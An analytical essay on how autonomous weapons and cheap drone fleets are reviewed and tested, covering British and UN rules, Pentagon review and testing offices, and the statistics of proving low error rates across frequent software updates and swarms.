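Britain reviews its weapons under Article 36 and also has a policy for all defence AI, from office software to weapons. The Ministry of Defence published this policy, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936), in November 2024. It turns five ethical principles from 2022 into duties for the people who buy, build and use AI. The principles cover the effect on people, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm, and reliability.

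Under JSP 936, each main defence organisation appoints a senior officer to answer for its use of AI. Project teams assess the risks of each system and refer the more serious risks to more senior people. These duties continue after a system enters service, so they would still apply to a retrained recogniser.

JSP 936 would cover even a semi-autonomous drone, which is exempt from the Pentagon's senior review, because the drone contains AI. Basing coverage on AI rather than autonomy is an advantage in Britain, where definitions of autonomy have caused some confusion. Lundgren and Wood recount that British doctrine in 2017 defined an autonomous system as one that could understand "higher-level intent and direction". Hardly any machine could have met that standard, so Britain could easily declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. In doctrine from 2022, Britain relaxed the definition but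 repeated that it has no armed autonomous aircraft and does not intend to develop any.

JSP 936 must cover both payroll programs and attack drones, so its rules can't be very specific about either. It sets no maximum rate at which a weapon may mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. Much depends on whether project teams grade their own risks honestly while they have delivery dates to meet. Ministers can also change the policy without a vote in Parliament.

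### The draft rules in Geneva

International rules could at least require states to answer the same questions. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The treaty restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its expert group works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, the group's task was to draft elements of a possible agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

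The December 2025 draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to keep the use and effects of these weapons within the law. Under the draft, states should put a responsible chain of command over each weapon and ensure that its users can anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks it can make by itself. It also called for a timely way to switch the weapon off "and/or" a mechanism such as self-destruction. A drone that has lost its radio link could therefore meet this last requirement with a timer that triggers such a mechanism.

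The draft's clause on modifications covered updates, but the draft did not mention swarms. Its closest provision was a limit on the number of attacks, and it is unclear whether that limit applies to each drone or to the whole fleet. A one-way drone can attack only once, so a limit on each drone would not restrict a launch of 300 drones. Another clause would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including by learning in use, but it does not cover a vendor retraining the recogniser offline.

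The experts' final text, adopted on 4 September 2026, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as "one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari warns that in a network of sensors, software and weapons, the combination that forms the "system" may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the definition might make the separate parts of such a network subject to Article 36 review, though Sari finds it unclear whether the experts intended that. This could be useful for drone fleets, because if 300 drones and the program that assigns their targets form one system, lawyers would have a reason to review them together.

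According to an automatic UN transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said before the adoption that the definition depends on what a weapon can do, not what it was designed to do. This makes the definition harder to avoid than the Pentagon's rules, whose exemption depends partly on intent. He also distinguished, much as the Pentagon does, between a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have chosen themselves and a whole class of objects, so the T-72 search mode would fall within the UN definition too.

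Like the Pentagon, the experts had trouble choosing a word for a large enough change. On 3 September the chair told delegates that "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous and that the text now used "material" instead, according to the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The new word is about as ambiguous as the old one.

The wording on legal reviews appears to have become firmer. The December draft said states "should" conduct them, while Türkiye described the September paragraph as one that uses "must". But Türkiye, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, stated for the record that each state would conduct reviews according to its own obligations. The United States could take the same position.

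In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC supported the July version as a basis for negotiations and praised its requirements for realistic testing and predictable behaviour. But it objected that the text did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also wanted to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry only civilians by the afternoon, and a drone sent to attack it might not detect the change. The limit would help most with large fleets, because no operator could recheck hundreds of targets like the bus.

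### What states agreed in November

At a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, states gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument, as JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. They postponed deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the drafting is finished.

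Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

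Russia had explained its position more fully in September, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions, argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced late deletions from the experts' text. It warned that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes.

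The argument that existing law is enough is stronger for indiscriminate attacks than for software updates. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, whether a person or a program chooses the target, and a new treaty could add little by repeating that. But Article 36 gives no test for when a software update needs another review, and it does not bind the United States. A new protocol could supply such a test, but only for the states that joined it.

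## How reviews and tests are carried out in practice

Each country will do its own reviewing and testing, whatever diplomats draft. The United States publishes many of its rules for autonomous weapons but very little about how officials apply them.

### The record of senior reviews

In March 2019, more than six years after the Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, a spokesperson stated that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* cited that answer in 2023, when officials had stopped giving such answers. The 2019 statement could mean that nobody had tried to build a weapon that needed the review, or that the armed services had classed all of theirs as exempt.

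In September 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities policy, confirmed only that officials were having "lots of conversations" about different systems. A senior Pentagon expert on autonomy had said in August that the process had started but the details were classified, so at least one weapon had probably entered review by then. How many weapons have entered review, and whether officials rejected any, remains unknown.

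Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because an enemy who learned how a drone recognises a T-72 could build better decoys. But an enemy would probably gain little from knowing how many reviews officials had held or how many weapons they had rejected.

Congress now gets more information than the public does. The defence act for 2025 requires reports to the defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* adds legal reviews to those reports and requires the Pentagon to notify the committees within 30 days of waiving a senior review. Each notice must explain the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. This partly fills a gap in the directive, but a vendor that updates its software every two weeks could issue two updates before the committees receive the notice.

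The notices must be unclassified, though they may include a classified annex, and the act doesn't require the committees to publish them. Any disclosures from the reports or notices had added little to public knowledge by late July 2026, when Just Security still knew of no report that the United States had deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon.

Neither requirement covers the decision to classify a drone as only semi-autonomous. If the Army classifies a drone that way, there is no waiver to report, and the drone doesn't belong in a report on autonomous weapons. For cheap drones, that classification may matter more than the senior review.

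### How Replicator's drones won approval

Hicks and Sherman's history is the fullest public account of approving a large drone fleet quickly. Both have an obvious stake in it, since Hicks launched Replicator and signed the 2023 version of the directive, and Sherman wrote the speeches. The Pentagon's security reviewers cleared the text before publication.

Hicks and Sherman brought everyone whose agreement they needed into the same conversation. Normally a regional command, the Joint Staff and a military service would each confirm in turn that a weapon met a need. For Replicator, they settled this together on a secure call. Hicks and Sherman list testers among the many officials who could each stop a programme but not approve one alone. They wanted these officials to share responsibility for delivering the drones.

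A tester who joins early can ask for the right data before the vendor finishes the design, but sharing responsibility for an 18-to-24-month deadline also gives the tester a reason to avoid causing delays. Hicks insisted at the time that Replicator was doing its paperwork in parallel and was not building weapons before their designs were complete.

Hicks and Sherman don't say how many test flights the drones made, how often they failed, or whether any went through senior review. Hicks had said in 2023 that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, so many of them may have been exempt from that review. According to the history, an earlier Pentagon programme tried out 23 experimental projects in the field and only nine proved mature enough to hand to the armed services, so field trials can evidently stop a project as well as speed one up.

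### From simulation to the range

Engineers usually begin testing a drone's autonomy in simulation, where they can run the software through thousands of artificial scenes overnight. They can put a school bus beside every tank without endangering anyone. But software that handles clean, computer-drawn buses well may still fail on a real one covered in mud.

Next, engineers connect real parts to the simulation. The drone's own computer sits on a bench and receives artificial camera pictures and position signals, as if it were flying. This can expose a processor that recognises a bus correctly but half a second too late. Flights over a test range then add wind, vibration and real jamming. In operational tests, ordinary troops replace the engineers and may find that they cannot read the abort warning in bright sunlight.

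Testers can also combine these methods, for example by flying one real drone while a computer simulates the other 299 and sends the real drone the radio messages they would send. This is a practical way to look for faults that appear only when many drones work together, provided the simulated drones behave like real ones.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the procedures for operational tests of weapons that use AI. It requires testers to combine live tests with simulation so that they can explore failures safely, and to check that the simulation represents the system faithfully.

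The manual's best safeguard is a set of secret test data. Developers train a recogniser on one collection of pictures, tune it on a second and measure it on a third, which they share with the testers. The testers keep a fourth collection that the developers never see. It must include conditions missing from the training pictures, such as, for a T-72 recogniser, tanks under fresh snow. Without this secret collection, a vendor could tune the software to pass the test. Even a secret collection becomes less reliable if testers use it every fortnight, because the vendor gradually learns which kinds of change pass. Testers can slow this by adding new pictures, which the manual lists as optional.

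The manual also requires test plans to include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. *Recall* is the share of real tanks that the software finds. *Precision* is the share of the things it calls tanks that really are tanks. Suppose the secret collection shows 100 T-72s and 10,000 civilian vehicles, and testers run both the old recogniser from the earlier example and the retrained one, which makes five times as many mistakes about civilian vehicles:

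| | Old recogniser | Retrained recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| T-72s found | 90 | 95 |
| Civilian vehicles mistaken for T-72s | 10 | 50 |
| Recall | 90% | 95% |
| Precision | 90% | 66% |
| Accuracy (all correct answers) | 99.8% | 99.5% |

A vendor could truthfully advertise better recall and almost unchanged accuracy. The problem shows up in the precision figure, but that figure also depends on the mix of pictures. With only 1,000 civilian vehicles in the collection, the retrained version's precision would be 95 per cent. Testers therefore need a mix that resembles what the drones will encounter in use. The manual sets no pass mark for any of these measures.

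The manual gives more practical guidance on software updates than the directive. It requires testing to keep pace with the development of the AI and continue after fielding. Testers must automate regression tests as far as possible and support ways to return a misbehaving weapon to an earlier version. The programme manager must decide in advance what will trigger new tests. This is better than arguing afterwards over the meaning of "substantially differ", but the manager also has a delivery date to meet, which may discourage setting triggers that require more testing.

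The manual does not apply to generative AI or to *reinforcement learning*, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. Engineers often use reinforcement learning to teach robots to manoeuvre or cooperate. If a swarm used it to learn how to divide up targets, the manual's procedures would not cover that part of its behaviour, but the directive's general testing duties still would. The Department of Defense plans to extend the manual when test methods mature.

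The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives engineers separate, non-binding advice on the tests they run during development. According to the guidebook, requirements are often too vague to test, "black box" software performs unpredictably in situations that nobody has tried, and measures of how well people and autonomous machines work together are still immature. It also warns that autonomy moves responsibility for safety from the user to designers, developers and testers. In the theory of meaningful human control, one would have to trace a drone's mistake to these people.

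Two of the methods it recommends suit software that changes often. In *runtime assurance*, a small, simple program monitors the complicated one and takes over if, for example, the drone is about to leave its permitted area. *Code isolation* keeps critical software separate from the rest, so that a new recogniser is less likely to disrupt the program that enforces the boundary. Engineers can then test the boundary program thoroughly and have some reason to trust it after an update. But it can't check whether an object identified as a tank inside the boundary is actually a bus. That would require a second recogniser, which could also make mistakes.

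AI tools are also likely to make updates more frequent. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 encourages developers to write software with them (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, and developers must record which models and significant datasets they used. These records would help investigators trace a fault. However, the approval rule may not cover a retrained recogniser, because retraining can change what a drone attacks without changing any code.

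### The Drone Dominance trials

One important similarity between the Gauntlets and operational tests is that users fly the drones, rather than the vendor's best pilots. The Gauntlets are also held often enough that a vendor whose drone fails in winter can bring a better one in summer.

A contest is designed to find the best drones on offer, and the best one may still be unsafe. The results the Pentagon has publicised cover things like range, number of sorties and vendor rankings. It isn't clear whether a drone earns points for distinguishing a tank from a bus, or loses them for flying on after its pilot orders it to abort. Those scores would matter much more for a drone like the Shrike version that homes in by itself after the enemy has jammed the link than for a plain first-person-view drone, whose pilot chooses the target and can steer away until the last moment.

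The second Gauntlet included 1,858 sorties, or about 81 per design. That is plenty to reveal a weak battery or a confusing controller, but operators could see a drone mistake a bus for a tank only if there were buses on the range. The results also describe only the software used in the test, so a vendor that wins an order and then updates its tracking software is selling a somewhat different drone from the one that competed.

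### The testing office after the cuts

Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. The director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) describes the office as the Pentagon's independent authority on whether new weapons work.

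In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth limited the Pentagon's testing office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Defense News' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*. Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. A letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026) states that the office's budget was reduced by almost 80 per cent and that it had 126 authorised civilian posts before the cut.

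The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that some posts had since been restored. Its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 30 civilian posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. The report's table shows only 89 for the month of the cut, so it may leave out part of the old office. The land warfare team, which would probably handle many small drones, went from 19 posts to four and has regained one.

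The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025, though by either count its staff shrank more. GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle, although the reorganisation streamlined some processes. Some staff had to oversee weapons outside their expertise, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth also ended the office's contractor support. Staff then lost access to a central store of test data for about two months, according to a GAO finding cited by Senator Warren's office.

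Outsiders can also see less, because by the end of July 2026 the office had taken its public annual reports off its website. Members of Congress demanded an explanation for the removal, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The reports were already unclassified, so protecting secrets is a weak reason for removing them.

In the defence act for 2026, Congress told the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. According to Liang, the Pentagon's 2027 request nonetheless proposes to cut the office's budget by two-thirds. It is unclear how much of that repeats the 2025 cut. The Senate's defence policy bill would give the office new duties towards autonomous weapons, but the money comes from a separate spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations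 Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion in total, but it is unclear whether this would reverse the office's cut. Hegseth's memo put the saving from the reorganisation at more than $300 million a year, or about 0.03 per cent of that total.

### Whether the office covers cheap drones

The Pentagon's testing rules apply to cheap drones, but its independent testing office, DOT&E, may never review them. The general instruction on operational testing covers weapons bought by standard and non-standard routes, according to DOT&E's *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information*. The manual on AI also covers both. But the office reviews and approves test plans only for programmes on its oversight list.

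By law it must oversee *major defense acquisition programs*, which Congress defines mainly by cost. At $1.1 billion over two years, Drone Dominance is probably too small to qualify automatically. The director can add other programmes but has rarely done so. As of February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the Pentagon's main fast-track route for new weapons, Scanlon reported, even though Congress had provided $10.6 million in 2024 to increase that number. In its letter, Senator Warren's office quotes GAO's concern that the services may be using fast-track routes to avoid testing requirements.

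A drone's cost is a poor guide to whether it needs an independent check. A $2,000 drone that misidentifies buses can kill as many civilians as a far more expensive missile, and a force is likely to launch many more of the drones. GAO asked whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee smaller and fast-track programmes. With 45 civilian posts, the office would struggle to do so even if Congress required it.

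If a drone is not on the list, its own service tests it. The services have operational test agencies that are separate from the offices buying the weapons, so testing isn't left entirely to the vendor and the buyer. But those agencies still answer to the leaders of a service that wants the drones.

### Who runs the fleets

Two new organisations are taking over much of the work. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that Hegseth ordered the creation of a "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems in July 2026. This office made the November announcement about deliveries to Central Command.

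On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer, with some of the powers of a military service. He promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" and to move decisions and money closer to front-line units, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. A memo of 30 November, reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating. The command's planners were to discuss its buying powers with Congress by the end of December. If Congress passes no legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

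If a soldier finds that a drone loses its target over water, the vendor might fix the fault in a week when the soldier, the buyer and the vendor work together. Under the old arrangement, the complaint may take months to reach an engineer.

The same closeness could weaken testing. A commander who has chosen a drone, paid for it and promised it to troops is badly placed to decide that it isn't ready. The mission statement in the November memo covers building, sustaining and adapting drones but does not mention testing them. Congress could still provide independent testers by giving the command a test agency whose head does not answer to the four-star commander. It could also put the command's drones on DOT&E's list by law. Without either, the people who ask for an update may also decide whether it needs more tests.

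### Whether testing costs lives or saves them

Hegseth's argument for speed has some merit, because soldiers can also die while waiting for a weapon. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon rushed thousands of mine-resistant vehicles to its troops, building, testing and fielding them at the same time. According to a figure Hicks and Sherman cite, casualties were about 75 per cent lower among troops riding in these vehicles than among those in Humvees. More soldiers would probably have died if the Pentagon had first spent a year on careful testing.

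But those vehicles used only proven technology. If one had a fault, it mostly endangered the people inside, who had every reason to report it. A drone that picks the wrong target endangers people who have no way to report the fault to the Pentagon, and if it hits a bus and explodes, nobody may find out how its software had classified the bus.

The M16 rifle is a closer precedent for a weapon that keeps changing. Its design had looked sound, but it jammed in combat in Vietnam. A House inquiry in 1967 traced much of the trouble to a seemingly minor change of gunpowder, which the Army had made without adequate test data. The malfunctions were among the scandals that later led Congress to create the testing office.

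DOT&E is the main body inside the Pentagon that judges weapons without answering to the service that buys them. GAO and the services' test agencies also do some of this work, so critics of the cuts overstate their case when they treat DOT&E as the only independent check on new weapons. Cutting it would save time only if its reviews were delaying the drones, and they can't have delayed programmes it never oversaw. A parts shortage unrelated to testing probably delayed the first Drone Dominance orders.

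Testing can also be made faster without weakening it. In December 2025 GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers and users from the start, test in repeated short rounds, and make more use of detailed computer models of each weapon. This approach would suit fortnightly updates much better than one large test at the end. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of the 13 recommendations, agreed partly with five, and rejected one. According to Senator Warren's office, it had acted on none of them by August 2026.

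## How much testing can prove about a large fleet

GAO advises testing in short, repeated rounds but doesn't specify how many trials each round needs. The statistical minimum depends mainly on how rare unintended engagements have to be. Calculating it means assuming that one trial doesn't affect another and that the trials resemble the fighting that follows, and both assumptions are harder to justify for large fleets.

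### Why it takes about 3,000 clean trials

An army might accept a drone only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 of its engagements are unintended. Testers would stage realistic engagements, with buses on the range as well as tanks, and record each time the drone attacked the wrong thing. If the drone's true error rate is p, the probability that it makes no errors is 1 − p in one trial and (1 − p)^n in n trials, as long as the trials are *independent*, meaning the result of one doesn't change the odds in another.

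A drone with too high an error rate could still pass by luck. Testers who want 95 per cent confidence must keep the chance of that to 5 per cent, so they need enough trials to bring (1 − p)^n down to 0.05. Solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The top of the fraction is about −3, and when p is small the bottom is almost exactly −p, so n is roughly 3/p. For p = 1 in 1,000, the exact answer is 2,995 trials without an error.

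A drone that passes testing may still make mistakes. If the rate of unintended engagements is exactly 1 in 1,000, a fleet that carries out 5,000 engagements makes 5 unintended ones on average.

A good drone can also fail the test. One that errs once in 10,000 engagements is ten times better than the army requires, yet it has about a one-in-four chance of making at least one error in 2,995 trials. Testers could decide in advance to tolerate one error, but they would then need about 4,740 trials to support the same claim. Measuring the error rate to within 20 per cent takes far more trials than showing that it is below a limit. Testers would have to see about 96 errors, which would take about 96,000 trials if the drone erred once in 1,000 engagements.

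*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same formulas to driverless cars. American road traffic kills about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

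Aircraft software has to meet a much stricter standard. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a flight computer that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. It calculates that testers running one copy continuously would wait more than a million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

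An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is a modest target, and testers could demonstrate it for a single version of a cheap drone. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without an error, more than the 200,000 drones that the Drone Dominance Program plans to buy. The second Gauntlet flew each design about 81 times. Even if every sortie had tested target choice without an error, the results would have ruled out only error rates above about 1 in 28.

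Testers usually know how the vendor built the drone and how its earlier versions behaved. That knowledge counts, but it has to be strong to make much difference, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They calculated that an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for 1,000 hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing.

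### A new release every fortnight

The Pentagon's directive requires more testing after a change but does not set a number of trials. If testers started over with each of 26 releases a year, they would need 77,870 clean trials a year, or about 213 a day.

Testers could avoid most of this work by counting earlier trials towards each new release. If 80 per cent of the evidence carries over, they treat 2,396 of the old trials as trials of the new software, and each later release needs only 599 new ones. The year's total falls to 2,995 + (25 × 599) = 17,970 trials.

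On their own, 599 clean trials show only that the error rate is below about 1 in 200. If every trial put a bus in front of the drone, 599 trials would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching the retrained recogniser in the earlier example, which mistook 1 bus in 200 for a tank. But an update that doubled the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 would have a 30 per cent chance of passing. The stronger claim of 1 in 1,000 depends on the old evidence still being valid.

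The best reason to carry evidence over from old trials is that the update can't have affected the behaviour they examined. If the recogniser and the boundary program run on separate hardware or in protected memory, as Littlewood and Strigini recommend, nearly all the evidence about the boundary still holds after retraining. But retraining can alter every value the recogniser has learned, so very little of the evidence about buses still holds. Testers would therefore do better to set a separate figure for each function than to apply a flat 80 per cent.

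Testers could also save the camera pictures from 2,995 earlier trials, run the new recogniser on them overnight and compare its decisions with the old one's. Complete agreement would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the two versions differ in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters of that kind. If the old version had an error rate below 1 in 1,000, the new one's would be below 2 in 1,000, though with somewhat less confidence because both findings have to be right. Replay can't show everything, because a drone that interprets the first picture differently may turn and record a different second picture.

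Some regulators already accept arguments of this kind. French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before, and American rules give a simpler route to market for a medical device that is substantially equivalent to one already sold. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how reliable an assessor can expect a new system to be, given the belief that it is no worse than the old one. In one example, the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. Before the new system is tested, its expected failure rate could still be as high as about 11 per cent, because those beliefs do not rule out a system that fails every time.

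Testing the new version removes most of that doubt quickly. Ten trials without a failure cut the worst case to about 0.5 per cent, and 1,000 cut it to about 0.1 per cent. This gives some support to carrying evidence over, although an expected rate, which averages over what the assessor thinks possible, is a weaker guarantee than a 95 per cent limit. The same work also shows that even an assessor who is certain that the new version is better can't simply use the old version's record as a starting point. That record may leave a small risk that the software is terrible, which a few trials would rule out. If the update has replaced that with a risk that the software is mediocre, the same trials are much less likely to reveal the problem.

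Confidence gained from testing also declines over a year of updates. If each of 25 updates independently has a 90 per cent chance of being no worse than the version before it, the chance that none of them makes the system worse is about 7 per cent.

A small software change can invalidate earlier trials. A drone might attack any object that its recogniser scores at 90 per cent or higher as a tank. If the vendor lowers that one setting to 80 per cent so that the drone stops ignoring muddy tanks, the drone will also attack any bus that scored 85 per cent in the earlier trials. Testers could identify those buses if they had recorded the scores, but if they had recorded only that the drone didn't attack, they would have to repeat the trials.

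Updates that repair faults need the same care. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can make software worse by any amount, and they see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the software for a long time afterwards. They cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a stage where a repair is as likely to do harm as good. In their own data on a command-and-control system, the gains from further testing and repair shrank. Between the system's 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold.

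Engineers can build trust through a series of small improvements, but each version has to stay in use long enough to establish its own track record, and two weeks is rarely enough. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) suggests that anyone who claims an AI service is reliable should name the software version and conditions the claim covers, and list the changes that would require a new assessment. The same practice would suit drones.

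### One bad condition in fifty

All these figures depend on errors being scattered at random, but drones that share software may make their errors together. A recogniser might work perfectly except when low sun shines on wet roads, and then get 5 per cent of engagements wrong. If that is one of 50 equally common conditions, the average error rate is still 1 in 1,000. But a mission of 5,000 engagements in that light would have about 250 errors, while missions in the other 49 conditions would have none.

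Testers who flew all 2,995 trials on one afternoon would have a 98 per cent chance of missing the problem. If they missed it, they would report, with apparent confidence, an error rate below 1 in 1,000. Commanders who read the report would expect an average of at most five errors per mission, and would have no warning that a mission could have 250.

To have a 95 per cent chance of meeting the bad condition at all, testers need 149 conditions drawn independently of one another, however many drones they fly in each. This comes from the same formula with p = 1 in 50. They must also fly enough drones in the bad condition to see one go wrong:

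| Drones flown in each condition | Conditions needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error | Total flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| 10 | 372 | 3,720 |
| 100 | 150 | 15,000 |

Testers with plenty of drones and few test days should fly many at a time, while those short of drones should spread them over as many conditions as possible. Neither group can test a fleet adequately in a fortnight at one site. Even if conditions differed on each of the 14 days, the chance of meeting the bad condition would be only about 25 per cent. Successive days on a desert range may differ little, and none will have wet roads.

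Reliability engineers know well why software errors cluster. Inputs that cause errors tend to resemble one another, so a program whose surroundings produce one such input may keep receiving them for a while. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of a driverless car that makes one mistake after another when driving conditions suddenly change.

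*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) uses a model with one number for how often the software fails and another for how likely one failure is to follow another. In the extreme case, every failure leads to another and every success to another success, so the first trial determines the result of all the rest. Software that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 uses then has almost a 99.99 per cent chance of passing every trial, whether testers run ten or ten million.

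If an assessor allows for the possibility that the trials were too easy or that whoever judged them missed errors, the confidence the assessor can safely claim rises at first as clean trials accumulate, then falls. This happens because a very long perfect run begins to suggest one of these flaws. Real drones are unlikely to be as extreme as the model, but a vendor who reports a million perfect trials should still have to show that they included some hard ones.

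Buying drones from several companies offers some protection, but less than it seems. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, programmers separately wrote 27 versions of the same program. When the researchers ran them on a million inputs, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Recognisers from all eleven winners of the first Gauntlet could misidentify a bus half hidden by smoke, especially if the vendors trained them on similar pictures.

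The limits of testing also make it hard to prove how much a second recogniser on the same drone adds. If each recogniser misidentifies 1 bus in 1,000 and their mistakes are independent, both will misidentify the same bus only once in a million times. If the same buses confuse both, the second recogniser adds nothing. Testers would need about three million trials without a joint error to show the one-in-a-million rate directly, so independence is very hard to prove. Separate recognisers are probably still better than one, but simply multiplying their error rates isn't justified.

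### Drones that affect one another

Errors also stop being independent when drones share information. If one drone mistakes a bus for a T-72 and sends the bus's position to 50 others, that single mistake can lead to 51 attacks. Even without radio messages, the first explosion changes the scene for the drones that follow. Smoke hides some vehicles, fires make others look hot, and ambulances arrive.

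For faults like these, each trial should be a whole mission. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 mission in 20 goes wrong in this way, testers would need 59 missions without such a failure. With 300 drones per mission, that is 17,700 flights to support a fairly weak claim. Testing smaller swarms would take fewer flights, but they may not have the same faults, because eight drones form only 28 pairs that could interfere with each other, while 300 form 44,850.

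Researchers have rarely tested even small swarms outdoors. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 recent papers on controlling robot swarms, checking them or assigning them tasks. Only 8 per cent reported an outdoor experiment, and only 1 per cent reported one with more than three drones. Armed forces may have run more such tests in secret.

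One set of experiments involved 140 outdoor flights, including six in which eight drones flew as a swarm. Every half-second or so, each drone calculated the space it could reach in the next four seconds and sent the result to the others. If two drones' spaces overlapped, they acted to avoid a collision. Sending the messages took 300 to 500 milliseconds, most of the time available, and that delay would probably grow in a larger swarm on the same radios. No drones collided in the six swarm flights, but at 95 per cent confidence that rules out only collision rates above about 39 per cent per flight. The experiments were meant to demonstrate the method, not to prove a collision rate.

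The average error rate of 1 in 1,000 holds only while weather and landscape alone determine how often the bad condition occurs. An enemy who discovers that low sun on wet roads confuses the drones can wait for it, or imitate it with lamps and water. If every mission then takes place in the bad condition, the error rate rises to 1 in 20, even though the software hasn't changed. The enemy may want to waste the drones on decoys, or to get pictures of a bus burning after a drone hits it.

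More trials under ordinary conditions would not prevent this. Testers need a team that behaves like the enemy, with time to study the drone and freedom to try tricks its designers didn't expect. Testers should then report both the average error rate and the rate in the worst condition the team found. If the team finds nothing, the result is encouraging, but its value depends on the team's skill, and testers can't use the formula to turn it into a probability.

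### Flying more drones, real and simulated

One could reply that armies can afford to crash cheap drones. At $5,000 each, 2,995 drones cost about $15 million. Using up 77,870 a year would cost about $389 million, a large share of a programme that has $1.1 billion for two years. With 80 per cent carry-over, that falls to about $90 million. Many trials need not destroy the drone. It can carry a dummy warhead and be ordered to turn away at the last moment, provided it has committed to a target before the order arrives.

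Low prices therefore make the basic 2,995 trials practical. But each trial also needs range time, realistic vehicles and someone to judge what the drone attacked. Butler and Finelli noted that checking whether a program's answer was right often takes longer than producing it. The trials count only if the drones run the software release that troops will use and the civilian vehicles are as varied as those in a real town. Most importantly, the trials must cover many conditions, and some of these, such as winter weather, come only once a year however little each drone costs.

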